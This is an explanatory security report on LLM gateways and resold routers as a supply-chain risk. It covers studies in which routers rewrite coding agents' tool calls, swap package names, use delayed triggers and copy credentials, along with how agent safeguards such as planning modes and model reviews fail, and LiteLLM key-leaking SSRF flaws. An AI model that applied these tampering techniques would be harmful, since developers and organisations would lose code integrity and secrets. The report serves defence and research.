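# LLM gateways as a supply-chain risk: request forwarding, usage quotas, plug-in hooks and model downloads

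## What an LLM gateway does and what it holds

An LLM gateway, also called an AI gateway or LLM proxy, is a server between applications and large language models (LLMs). It accepts requests in one format, checks who sent them, and forwards each one to one of several models. Organisations install gateways because each upstream provider (a company or server that runs a model) has its own request format, keys and bill, and any provider can have an outage. With a gateway, an application needs only one address and one key, and the organisation can see who is spending how much.

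This arrangement also concentrates risk, because the gateway holds the keys to every model behind it, prompts and responses pass through it in readable form, and it often runs plug-in code that its own developers did not write.

### The main products

LiteLLM is a gateway that an organisation installs on its own machines. It gives applications one address for more than 100 model providers. It also brokers connections under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, call LiteLLM the dominant open-source product in the field. They report roughly 40,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 240 million downloads of its container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software. For New API, an open-source template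 that grew out of an earlier project, One API, they report 25,400 stars and 1.25 million image downloads.

Portkey, a commercial gateway, was processing trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a month by April, according to the press release in which the security company Palo Alto Networks announced that it intended to buy Portkey (*Establishes the AI Gateway as mission-critical control plane for autonomous agents*, 2026). OpenRouter is a marketplace that developers use over the internet without installing a gateway. In August, OpenRouter (2026) reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day, over 400 models, and more than 10 million developers and companies as users. The payments company Stripe (2026) announced on 16 November that it had completed its purchase of OpenRouter.

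None of these figures counts running gateways. Automated build systems download the same software repeatedly, and a program can also use the LiteLLM package as a library to call models without a gateway. The most striking figure, 95 million monthly downloads of LiteLLM's Python package, comes from *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a post from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing product. LiteLLM is clearly very widespread, but download counts don't show how many organisations are exposed.

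A large share of the public evidence on gateway security also concerns LiteLLM, mostly because it is easy to study and its popularity attracts both researchers and thieves. Its documentation is detailed, and anyone can read its source, install a copy and legally attack that copy. A company that runs a closed service can fix a flaw without outsiders learning of it. The number of published LiteLLM flaws is therefore a poor guide to whether it is less safe than its rivals.

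### The path of one request

Suppose a company runs LiteLLM, and one of its developers uses a coding agent, a program that edits and runs code under a model's direction. When the agent needs help with a failing test, it sends a request to the gateway's address along with a virtual key. The gateway issues each virtual key to a user or team, with its own permissions, budget and rate limit, and no provider would accept the key.

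According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway looks the key up in a cache, then in its database if the cache has no entry, and checks that the key is valid and within budget. In an installation that Intel documents, a request with an invalid key stops here with an error. The gateway then applies rate limits, in requests and tokens per minute, to the server as a whole and to the key, the user and the team.

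The gateway does not debit the quota at this point because the cost depends on the length of the response, which the model has not yet generated. LiteLLM records the spending in a background task, only after the response has gone back to the client. AISIX, a gateway from the company API7, similarly checks the number of requests before the call and updates its token counters afterwards. A budget check therefore compares the limit with past spending and leaves out requests still in progress.

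A hook is a point at which a program runs plug-in code, for example before the gateway forwards a request or after a response arrives. In LiteLLM, the operator writes a Python file and names it in the configuration, and the gateway loads it. According to LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests*, one hook runs before the call to the model and can refuse the request or rewrite it, including the choice of model. Another runs in parallel with the call, so a content check there can withhold the response but may run too late to keep the prompt from the provider. Other hooks can change the response, error messages and headers that the gateway returns.

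Companies use hooks to strip personal data or enforce their own rules. The plug-in code needs broad powers to do this, and it runs inside the gateway with the gateway's own access. It can also fail silently. In earlier versions of LiteLLM, if an operator's configuration pointed to a Python class instead of an instance of that class, the gateway started normally and served traffic but never ran the hook.

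The gateway now chooses a deployment, which is a model endpoint in its list with an address and a provider key. Several deployments can share a model name, and LiteLLM spreads traffic across this group. If one deployment fails, the gateway tries another in the group and stops using the failed one for a set period, called the cooldown. If the whole group fails, the gateway can switch to a fallback model.

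The gateway then translates the request into the provider's format, attaches the provider key and sends it. The developer never holds that key. To the provider, everyone behind the gateway can look like a single customer. A field in the request can identify the end user, but the client fills it in and can put anything there. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, an operator can make the gateway overwrite the field with a fingerprint of the virtual key, though this setting is off by default.

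The response may contain a tool call, a structured instruction for the agent program to carry out, such as running a shell command. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine and can install packages, so a tool call runs with the developer's permissions. The agent executes the call and puts the result into a new request, which starts the cycle again. Fixing a single failing test can send many such exchanges through the gateway.

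A gateway may also connect to servers that don't host models. For example, some providers accept images but not links to them, so LiteLLM downloads the image from the address in the caller's request, up to 50 megabytes by default. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) abuses this kind of behaviour by making a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. This is useful to attackers because the server can often reach internal machines that outsiders cannot. A gateway adds another danger because it routinely attaches keys to the requests it sends.

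### Where the encryption ends

Web traffic normally travels under TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. When a client uses a gateway, one TLS connection runs from the client to the gateway and a separate one runs from the gateway to the provider. The prompt is decrypted at the gateway, so TLS does not protect it all the way from the client to the provider. LiteLLM encrypts the connection to the provider by default, but the operator has to configure a certificate to encrypt the connection from the client.

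Between the two connections, all traffic is in plain text. According to Xie and colleagues, this exposes the user's prompts, tool definitions and outputs, any credentials in the traffic, and the tool calls the provider returns. They call this position a machine-in-the-middle "by design", since a gateway could hardly choose models, translate formats or count tokens without access to the content.

Anyone who can read the text at the gateway can also change it. The client's TLS check confirms only that the client has reached the real gateway. Xie and colleagues note that an agent cannot tell from outside whether a response is the provider's own or a substitute. Fu and colleagues likewise find no mechanism that compares what the provider produced with what the agent finally executes. A company can therefore trust a tool call no more than it trusts the gateway that delivered it.

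### What the gateway stores

Provider keys are an obvious target. A thief can use a stolen key to run up charges on the organisation's account, and organisations often keep the keys to all their providers in one gateway. Some keys give access to more than models. LiteLLM can reach models through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex services, where the credential may belong to a cloud account and carry any other rights the organisation has attached to it.

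The master key gives full administrative control of the gateway. In LiteLLM, its holder can create other keys. According to LiteLLM, an administrator can manage every team and user, change budgets, and create or delete anyone's keys, and a virtual key that belongs to an administrator carries all of these powers unless someone has restricted the key itself. Anyone who finds such an unrestricted key in a forgotten configuration file gains nearly as much control as the master key would give them.

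According to LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB*, the database also contains the virtual keys with their permissions, the model configurations, the budgets, and a log entry for each request with its cost, timing, model and key. The log includes the content of prompts and responses only if the operator turns this on, according to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*. A gateway that caches responses also keeps prompts and completions in its cache, and the operator may have connected an outside logging service that receives the content separately.

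LiteLLM encrypts provider keys and other credentials in the database but leaves logs and cached prompts in plain text. It derives the encryption key from a secret set by the operator. If the operator hasn't set one, it uses the master key, so the same secret gives admin access to the gateway and decrypts the stored credentials. The encryption helps if someone steals a copy of the database, but it does little against someone who runs code inside the gateway, because the gateway must decrypt provider keys to use them.

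LiteLLM can also connect to secret managers, the dedicated vaults that cloud companies offer, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This gets keys out of the gateway's database, but the gateway still needs a cloud credential to fetch them, and an intruder could find that credential too.

### Three arrangements

Writers on the subject often use "gateway" and "router" interchangeably, and in doing so they blur a difference in who has to trust whom.

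An organisation can run a gateway itself and connect it to hosted providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It then decides who administers the server, which hooks run and what the logs keep. It also has to apply security updates, and an intruder who breaks into the server could steal its provider keys. This kind of gateway does not download models. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay on the provider's machines, and the gateway exchanges only requests and responses with them. Malicious model files are therefore no threat to it, but a malicious software package could still compromise it.

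A router, in the narrower sense, is a gateway that someone else runs and sells or gives access to. OpenRouter is the best-known example, and there are many smaller resellers. A customer who uses the router's own provider accounts puts only a router key at risk, not provider keys, but sends every prompt to an outside company and acts on whatever it returns. Wang and Tian (2026) warn in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that a dishonest router could also pass off a cheaper model as the one the customer requested. Its logs would still show the requested model, because the party that picks the provider and the fallback also writes the records that explain and bill those choices.

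In the remaining arrangement, the gateway forwards requests to servers that download and run models with openly available weights. The Intel installation works this way, with LiteLLM forwarding requests to a Llama model on the organisation's own cluster, and sample configurations in LiteLLM's documentation point to model servers at local addresses. Prompts can stay within the organisation. But the model servers fetch large files from public repositories, sometimes including Python code that the server then runs, which creates a risk that the hosted arrangement lacks. The model server is the machine directly exposed to this risk, though the gateway is often on the same internal network.

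Organisations can mix these. A company's own gateway may list a commercial router as one of its providers. Two gateways run by different operators then hold the plain text of each request sent through that router.

### Supply-chain attacks and "dependency injection"

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the target gets from someone else, such as a package, build tool, update or model file, and waits for the target to install it. For example, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recounts that in March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, while the source code on GitHub stayed clean.

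A gateway is both a customer and a supplier in this chain, since it depends on packages that other people maintain and every agent behind it acts on the responses it delivers. Fu and colleagues count routing services as part of the LLM supply chain because of this supplier role. On their view, it is a supply-chain attack when a router alters a command in transit, even if every package on the server is genuine.

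The phrase "dependency injection" has two meanings that are easily confused. In software design, it is an ordinary, harmless technique in which a program receives its components at run time instead of building them itself. For instance, a web server might give each request handler a ready-made database connection, which makes the handler easier to test. Some writers on security use the same phrase for slipping a malicious package in among the packages a program relies on, which is more clearly called a "malicious dependency". The two are unrelated, so a mention of dependency injection in a gateway's documentation is not evidence of a malicious package.

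### Four positions for an attacker

How serious a flaw is depends on where the attacker has to stand to use it.

The operator runs the gateway, so they don't need to break in. Xie and colleagues model a malicious operator who can run any code on the host, read and write its databases, and choose which provider account serves a request, while the provider and the model remain honest. The operator of a bought router is a stranger to the customer. A company's own gateway is run by its IT department, but an intruder who takes over the server gains the same powers.

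An ordinary tenant is a user or team that shares the gateway with others under its own virtual key. In LiteLLM, the tenant has the lowest role, internal user, below team administrators, organisation administrators and the administrator of the whole platform. A malicious tenant may try to exhaust a shared resource, make the gateway contact an address it should not, or gain a higher role. The attacker may also be an outsider, because virtual keys end up in scripts, laptops and code repositories, and anyone who finds one gets a tenant's access.

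An outsider on the network has no key but can reach the gateway's address. This attacker needs a flaw in the code that runs before the key check, or a route that lacks the check. Anyone can reach a gateway that faces the internet. If the gateway is on an internal network, only people and programs already inside can reach it directly, though an SSRF flaw in a neighbouring server can let an outsider send requests through that server.

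The attacker in the last position controls code or a model that the system downloads. This attacker may never send the gateway a request. The organisation's own machines download the malicious package, plug-in or model file, so a firewall against incoming traffic doesn't stop the attack. Once the code runs, it has the rights of the process that loaded it. On a gateway, it can read the provider keys, while on a model server it can access the machine that runs the model and whatever else that machine can reach.

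## Resold routers that rewrite commands and take credentials

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic attempt to measure how often router operators abuse their access to customers' traffic. They tested 428 routers, mostly cheap ones. Nine put malicious code into responses, and someone later used planted cloud credentials that had passed through 17 of the routers.

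### The market for resold access

Many customers use routers because they can't easily buy from the provider. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, buying Claude directly from China requires a VPN and an overseas credit card, while resellers known as "transfer stations" accept Alipay. Community lists rank these resellers by price and uptime. ChinaTalk distinguishes them sharply from aggregators such as OpenRouter, which charge standard rates under agreements with the providers. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on Liu and colleagues' paper, reports that thousands of anonymous sellers run services built on the open-source templates One API and New API. Some sellers on the Chinese marketplace Taobao have more than 30,000 repeat purchases.

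Other services cost nothing. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 513 open-source projects that turn the free use a provider offers through its chat website or app into an interface for other programs. Of these projects, 93% date from 2026. Of the 62 services with available terms, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved.

Hou and colleagues, who studied the misuse of free access rather than attacks on users, traced 1,588 routes to a model. In 210 of them, the product returned only text, so the project's own code had to turn that text into tool calls. Someone who connects a coding agent to such a service runs commands that the intermediary assembled, even if everyone involved is honest.

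### Changing commands and copying secrets

Liu and colleagues distinguish two attacks. In the first, payload injection, the router changes a tool call after the model produces it. The altered call still has a valid format and names the tool the model chose, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. For example, if the model tells the agent to run an installer from a software maker's website, the router could change the address to an attacker's website.

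In a variant of payload injection that Liu and colleagues call "dependency-targeted injection", the router replaces the name of a package in a command with the name of a malicious one that the attacker has already placed in the same public index. The command still downloads from a reputable source, and the malicious package can stay on the developer's machine after they stop using the router.

In secret exfiltration, the router searches the traffic for keys and passwords and keeps copies. It doesn't alter the requests or responses, so the customer has nothing to detect. A coding agent's traffic includes the files it has opened and sometimes environment variables, where developers often store keys.

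An intruder who takes over a company's own gateway can carry out both attacks too.

### The four-stage test

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on a close reading of the full paper, describes the four stages of the test.

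The researchers registered an account with each router and obtained a key. They then connected a coding agent through the router and gave it a random selection of tasks, some their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a public set of command-line tasks. The agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps malicious commands away from real systems. These tasks lead an agent to run shell commands, install packages and edit files, so a malicious router had many opportunities to attack.

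In the third stage, the agent carried out every tool call it received while the sandbox monitored for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. Finally, a separate AI agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The benign category is needed because non-malicious routers also alter responses, for example when translating between formats. Liu and colleagues counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or dependency, not if the tool call was merely garbled or odd.

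To detect theft, Liu and colleagues planted canary credentials in the traffic, which are working keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any activity on one is therefore a warning. They counted a router as having touched a canary if a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, passed through it and AWS later recorded activity attributable to that key.

This definition misses an operator who copies a key and never uses it. Activity on a key also does not prove that the router's own operator stole it. According to *The Cost of Proxies*, the key could have leaked at any later point in a chain of routers, or an automated scanner could have found and tried it.

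### What the routers did

One of the 28 paid routers and eight of the 400 free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen free routers used an AWS canary credential. One free router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key the researchers had planted, and they lost less than $50. They did not see any planted credentials used after they sent traffic through the paid routers.

The paid sample is too small to compare with the free one. The rate was 3.6% for paid routers (one in 28) and 2% for free ones, but sampling error alone means the true paid rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. Liu and colleagues conclude that paying for access makes the service more stable but does not prove that tool calls arrive intact. That seems right, though their figures also can't show that paid routers are worse.

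Two of the free routers injected code only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent ran commands without asking for approval and the project used Rust or Go. Neither a ten-request test of the first router nor months of using the second on a Python project would have revealed an injection.

A longer test would expose a router that waits for 50 requests before misbehaving, but the tester doesn't know how long to wait, or which project, tool or time of day might trigger a different router. Liu and colleagues conclude that no test of fixed length can guarantee that a router is benign. Their own test has the same limit, so the sample may have contained more malicious routers than the nine they caught.

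### How far the figures reach

The sample is not representative of gateways in general. As *The Cost of Proxies* points out, it is a convenience sample from the part of the market where trouble is most likely. Liu and colleagues tested what they call the commodity market, mostly in Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and left out enterprise and invitation-only services. They mention LiteLLM and OpenRouter as background but tested neither. Two software templates, sub2api and new-api, account for most of the free routers, so the 400 are less varied than one would expect from a sample that size.

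*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of different services, which confirmed no cases of injection. Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays (their word for routers) that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and checked whether 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests contained harmful packages, commands or destinations. Four relays returned tool calls when the request had disabled them. This was not necessarily an attack, since a relay could have lost the setting while translating the request. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, no relay returned disabled tool calls.

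The two studies don't contradict each other. Wu and colleagues mostly chose services with an English interface, public prices, and payment by credit card or PayPal, which excludes much of the market that Liu and colleagues sampled. They also sent standalone, harmless requests and did not execute the tool calls they received. These tests would not trigger a router that acts only when it detects a long session, a credential or an auto-approving agent. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues say the rates from the two studies can't be pooled.

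Their sample of 20 relays is also small. If 2.1% of relays injected code into every response, a sample of that size would include no such relay about 65% of the time. The result is mildly reassuring about relays of this type, but it can't rule out a rate as high as the commodity market's.

### How honest-looking routers become dangerous

A router can expose its customers even if its operator intends no harm. Liu and colleagues ran two studies of how this happens, one with a leaked key and one with poorly protected servers.

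For the leaked-key study, the researchers posted one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequent. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at least one session showed several different credentials.

The developers in those sessions may have thought they were buying ordinary access, but their prompts were running on a stranger's account through a leaked key. Liu and colleagues can't always tell whether a router operator picked up the key, an unrelated person did, or it entered a longer chain of resellers. In each case, whoever controls the account can read the traffic that other people send with the key.

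In the other study, researchers set up decoy relay servers, with known weaknesses or weak passwords, on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of this may have been the automated scanning that any exposed server attracts. But people also began to send real work through the decoys, presumably because a relay with a weak password gives them model access to use or resell.

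The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and responses. The researchers found 99 different credentials in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, all 440 sessions gave the relay a way to run shell commands on the user's machine. In 401 sessions (91%), the agent was already running commands without asking for approval.

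An attacker in the researchers' position could therefore have compromised those 401 sessions with a plain rewritten command and no clever triggers. The 91% figure comes from people whose traffic ended up on a badly secured relay, so it may be too high for developers in general, but these people are the most exposed to the attack. Liu and colleagues kept only aggregate data and hashed fingerprints of what they saw.

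### A worked example: four routers in a row

Routers buy from one another, which makes these risks harder to judge. Liu and colleagues describe a developer who buys access from a Taobao reseller. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator. The aggregator routes requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company that hosts the model. All four can read the request and the response in plain text. The developer chooses only the reseller and can't see the rest of the path. If one of the intermediaries alters a tool call, the others can't tell.

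Suppose each router on a four-hop path independently has a 9 in 428 chance of being malicious, or about 2.1%. The chance that none of the four is malicious is (1 − 9/428)⁴, or about 92%. About 8% of four-hop paths would then contain at least one malicious router, about four times the risk of a single hop.

Neither assumption is safe. The 2.1% comes from a convenience sample of commodity routers, and there is no reason to apply it to OpenRouter or the model's host. If only the reseller and the aggregator carry that risk, the figure falls to about 4%.

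The 2.1% isn't strictly a rate per hop, either. Liu and colleagues tested each router from the customer's side, so if a router passed requests to others, an injection by any of them counted against the router being tested. To the extent that the 428 routers were already chains, the calculation counts some of the risk twice. Hidden triggers could make it understate the risk. If testing missed most of the malicious routers and the true rate was 10% per hop, about 34% of four-hop paths would contain one.

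The hops are probably not independent, because resellers run the same templates, exchange keys in the same groups and may buy from the same wholesalers. If the average rate stays at 2.1%, this clustering reduces the share of paths with a malicious hop, because more of the malicious hops fall on the same paths. In the extreme case, where the hops on a path are either all malicious or all honest, the share falls to 2.1%. But a customer whose reseller belongs to a bad cluster may face a risk far above 8%.

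### Whether coding agents act on altered responses

A rewritten command does harm only if the agent runs it. Liu and colleagues tested how four agent programs handle altered responses. They built a research router, Mine, to carry out their attacks and connected it to Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw, then sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each program. None of the programs checked whether a response was what the provider had sent. The altered tool calls were in a valid format 100% of the time for ordinary payload injection and 99.6% of the time for package substitution.

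Those figures show only that the programs accept the altered calls as well-formed. A permission prompt or a sandbox might still stop the command. Fu and colleagues used a framework they call SIDEL to measure what happens after a program accepts an altered call.

SIDEL puts a router under the researchers' control between a coding agent and its provider. It first records a normal run, including every response from the provider. It can then replay those responses, so that the model's natural variation doesn't affect the comparison. For an attack, SIDEL alters one response during the replay, at a randomly chosen turn, and records what the agent does to the code and the machine. Each run uses its own isolated container.

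Fu and colleagues wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data, and supply-chain attacks. They tried each one on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems from GitHub, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration. They tested the agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, and made the alterations at four levels of subtlety.

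The main measure is the defence success rate, the share of malicious tool calls that the agent's safeguards block before execution. In their most autonomous modes, all four agents had a rate of 0% at all four levels. This is not very surprising, since these modes exist to run commands without asking for approval.

The rate was also 0% in the more cautious modes, which is more troubling. Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent is supposed to read files without changing anything. Fu and colleagues found that this restriction exists only as an instruction to the model. A malicious router inserts its tool call after the model has finished, so the instruction has no effect on that call. Other modes ask a model to review risky actions, but the review request travels through the same router, which could tamper with the review too.

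In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code. It made a plan, read the relevant file and looked at the tests. On the fourth turn, the router inserted a command, unrelated to the bug, to download a script from the internet and run it. The agent executed the command without any review.

A developer might not notice that a malicious command ran, because the agent usually still completes its task. Fu and colleagues measured Claude Code's task success rate with and without an injection, using four models. The rate fell by less than one percentage point with two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus.

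The 0% figure does not cover Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person for approval. Fu and colleagues left it out because they were studying automated behaviour. A careful developer might well have refused the command in the SQLFluff run. The study also used only three tasks and ran each combination once, and the researchers chose the malicious calls for variety, not to match how often real attackers use them. The exact rates will differ elsewhere, but the reasons the safeguards failed do not depend on the particular tasks.

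### What a customer can do

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can set up without help from the provider or the router. All of their figures come from synthetic samples that their own scripts generated, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against real attackers.

The most effective defense was a policy gate, which checks each shell command before the agent runs it. The gate blocks any command that downloads from a domain or installs a package outside the user's approved lists. It blocked all 500 samples of ordinary payload injection and all 500 samples of package substitution. It also blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites missing from the domain list. The package list is essential because a gate that checks only domains would let through a malicious package from a reputable index.

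An attacker who knows about the gate can keep the command within the approved lists, and in a simple test of this, every sample got through. Liu and colleagues still consider the gate the strongest defence now available, but only as a coarse filter for obvious attacks.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call on suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns, without an original to compare it with. It flagged 89% of ordinary injections, but only about half of the package substitutions and half of the injections that used triggers. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which would mean about 13 false alarms in a session with 200 harmless calls. When tuned to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of ordinary injections and almost no package substitutions.

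The remaining defence is a local log. It doesn't block attacks, but if a router later turns out to be malicious, users can check the log to see which sessions went through it and which credentials it could have read. Each entry records the request, the response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a fingerprint of the raw response. An entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes, so ten thousand need only about 13 megabytes. The log also needs protection, since it would otherwise become another store of secrets.

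Fu and colleagues got much weaker results from a similar list of approved domains and packages. On Claude Code, it stopped between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how subtle the alteration was. The results probably differ because the two tests used different attacks. Liu and colleagues' 100% result covers only commands that download or install something, which is what their gate checks for. Of Fu and colleagues' 400 malicious calls, 123 write or edit files instead of running a shell command, and a shell command can also do damage without downloading or installing anything.

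They also tried having a separate model review each call, over a direct connection to the provider so that the router couldn't interfere. This stopped between 39% and 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewer and how subtle the alteration was. Some types of tool call never reached the reviewer.

Both methods blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the approved list's blocks and 9% to 53% of the reviewing models' blocks. Developers may well switch the protection off if this many blocks are mistaken.

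Other precautions don't depend on recognising a bad command. The simplest is to bypass the router and connect directly to the provider. For developers who can't do that, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* advises against ever running auto-approved sessions through a router they don't control. A sandbox also limits what a malicious command can reach, although it doesn't show whether the model or the router wrote the command.

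No check on the customer's machine can settle that. Either the provider would have to sign each response, as Liu and colleagues and *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) propose, or the router would have to be sealed inside hardware that its operator can't read, which is Xie and colleagues' approach.

A signature would not prevent credential theft, because the router reads the credentials in the request before the provider has produced a response to sign. Developers who use an ordinary router have to keep secrets out of the traffic where they can and give each key as few permissions as possible. If they suspect a router, they should replace every key that has passed through it.

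## Requests sent to an address the caller chose

Even when a gateway's operator is honest, an ordinary tenant can sometimes extract secrets by making the gateway send a request to an address the tenant chose. LiteLLM had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-84377, which became public on 2 September 2026. Anyone with a valid virtual key could redirect a model request to their own server, and the gateway attached the organisation's provider key to the request. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10.

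That rating seems low for what the attacker gains. An attacker who steals the provider key can call the provider directly, bypassing the gateway's budgets, rate limits and logs. Revoking the attacker's virtual key doesn't stop this, so the organisation has to replace the provider key. The flaw also let a tenant send requests to internal services that only the gateway could reach, which is the more familiar form of SSRF.

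### Why a caller can name an address at all

In most requests, the caller names only a model, and the gateway takes the address and the provider key from the matching deployment. LiteLLM also accepts settings that apply to a single request. The api_base field holds the address to call, and other fields can supply a list of models, a set of fallbacks, or the name of a credential stored in the gateway.

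Letting the caller choose the address has legitimate uses. A team might run a model on its own server and want the company gateway to log the calls, without asking an administrator to register every experiment. An administrator adding a new model wants to check that its address and key work before saving them. LiteLLM has a connection test for this, which makes a real call using the settings in the request.

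The feature is safe only if the address and the key come from the same person. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), an entry the security company labels AI-generated, explains that the gateway must clear the operator's stored key whenever a caller overrides the address. The caller then has to supply a key as well.

To exploit CVE-2026-84377, a tenant sends a request with a valid virtual key and the address of the tenant's own server. The gateway's check for overrides misses the address because of where the tenant put it, so the gateway doesn't clear the stored provider key. The code that prepares the outgoing call does find the address and uses it in place of the provider's. The gateway then sends the request, with the provider key attached, to the tenant's server, where the tenant can read the key.

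### Why a list of forbidden fields failed

LiteLLM's checks looked for particular field names. This would work if a request were a flat list of fields, but a field can contain other fields, which can contain fields of their own.

Suppose a check rejects requests with a field called "address" but examines only the outermost level of each request. A request with "address" inside a permitted field called "settings" will pass. If the gateway later unpacks "settings" and applies the contents, the forbidden field takes effect.

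The checks had gaps beyond nesting. According to OSV, they did not cover every sensitive field, and they missed equivalent values in the URL path and in form data, where brackets in a field's name can express nesting. The checks were spread over five source files. According to SentinelOne, each file applied different checks, and none inspected every sensitive field in every format.

A longer list of names would not have solved this, because the code that checked requests read them differently from the code that acted on them. Any such difference could let a request bypass the check. Each new feature that accepts settings can add another difference, and if the check misses it, the gateway sends the key.

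### The fix, the workarounds and the version numbers

LiteLLM's patches make the checks consistent across the request body, the path and form data. One new function rejects destinations that callers supply as web addresses, and another extracts nested form fields for checking. This is an improvement, but the gateway apparently still has to detect an override before it can block it or remove the key, so a field or format that the developers overlooked could reintroduce the vulnerability.

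For organisations that can't upgrade immediately, SentinelOne recommends a firewall that lets the gateway connect only to approved providers. It also suggests filtering out the sensitive fields before requests reach LiteLLM. The filter is weaker because it is another list of forbidden fields and can fail in the same way. SentinelOne also advises replacing the provider keys after the upgrade, because a patch doesn't protect a key that someone has already copied.

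The records differ on which versions are safe. OSV lists two fixed releases, 1.88.6 and 1.96.2, which would make every version before 1.88.6 vulnerable, along with every version from 1.89.0 up to but not including 1.96.2. HOL Guard, a service that collects vulnerability records, also shows data from package feeds that list nine fixed releases, one for each line of versions from 1.88 to 1.96. The seven extra releases cover the lines from 1.89 to 1.95. For the 1.92 line, for example, the fixed release is 1.92.2, so a company running that version would be vulnerable according to OSV but patched according to the package feeds.

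The longer list is probably right, since it contains both releases from the shorter one and gives a patch for each release line between them. Version 1.96.2 or later is safe according to both lists. The rule "1.88.6 or later" is unsafe because it includes 1.92.0, which has the flaw.

OffSeq's threat-tracking page *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) had no record of anyone exploiting the flaw as of 1 December, and no public exploit code. It estimated a 0.5% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. This is mildly reassuring, but a theft of this kind would be easy to miss because the attacker is an authorised user sending what looks like a model request, and the stolen key works from anywhere.

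### The same error since 2024

LiteLLM had a simpler version of this problem two years earlier. In CVE-2024-6587, published in September 2024, a caller could put an address in an ordinary chat request, and LiteLLM would send the request there with the gateway's OpenAI key. LiteLLM didn't check for such an address, so the caller didn't have to hide it. OSV's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024) identifies version 1.38.10 as vulnerable.

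OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026), the Python package database's record of the same flaw, rates it 7.5, one point higher than CVE-2026-84377. The only scoring input that differs is whether the attacker needs an account, and the 2024 flaw is scored as not requiring one.

LiteLLM fixed CVE-2024-6587 in version 1.44.8 with a guard that rejects the address field, but the guard checks only the top level of the request. In April 2026, the security company Escape described how the same field could get past the guard in an administrator-only connection test for search tools. Escape also found a flaw that let any authenticated user make LiteLLM fetch a file from an address they chose. The gateway's error messages included the destination it had tried to reach, which would help an attacker map an internal network.

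The features that connect LiteLLM to outside tools through MCP had similar flaws. *CVE-2026-12774*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes one in the connection test for MCP servers, affecting versions up to 1.82.2. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12798* describes another in the code that loads tool specifications, affecting versions 1.82.0 to 1.82.2, and lists no official fix. Both features need someone to supply an address, so each needs its own decision about who may do so.

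Another advisory concerns LiteLLM's connection test for models. To keep keys out of LiteLLM's configuration file, an operator can write a reference to a secret there, and the gateway looks up the value when it needs it. But the connection test also looked up references that arrived in a request. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3476* (2026), a privileged caller could use this to make LiteLLM read files on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in 1.83.10-stable.

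That advisory has a severity score of only 2.1, partly because it assumes the attacker already has administrator or similar rights. Meanwhile, attackers were sending thousands of requests to the same connection test.

### What Zenity's decoys recorded

The security company Zenity runs a global network of honeypots, decoy servers that imitate AI systems and record what attackers send. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts across the network. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* analyses 2,721 requests sent from 21 internet addresses to decoy LiteLLM gateways between 7 April and 1 June 2026.

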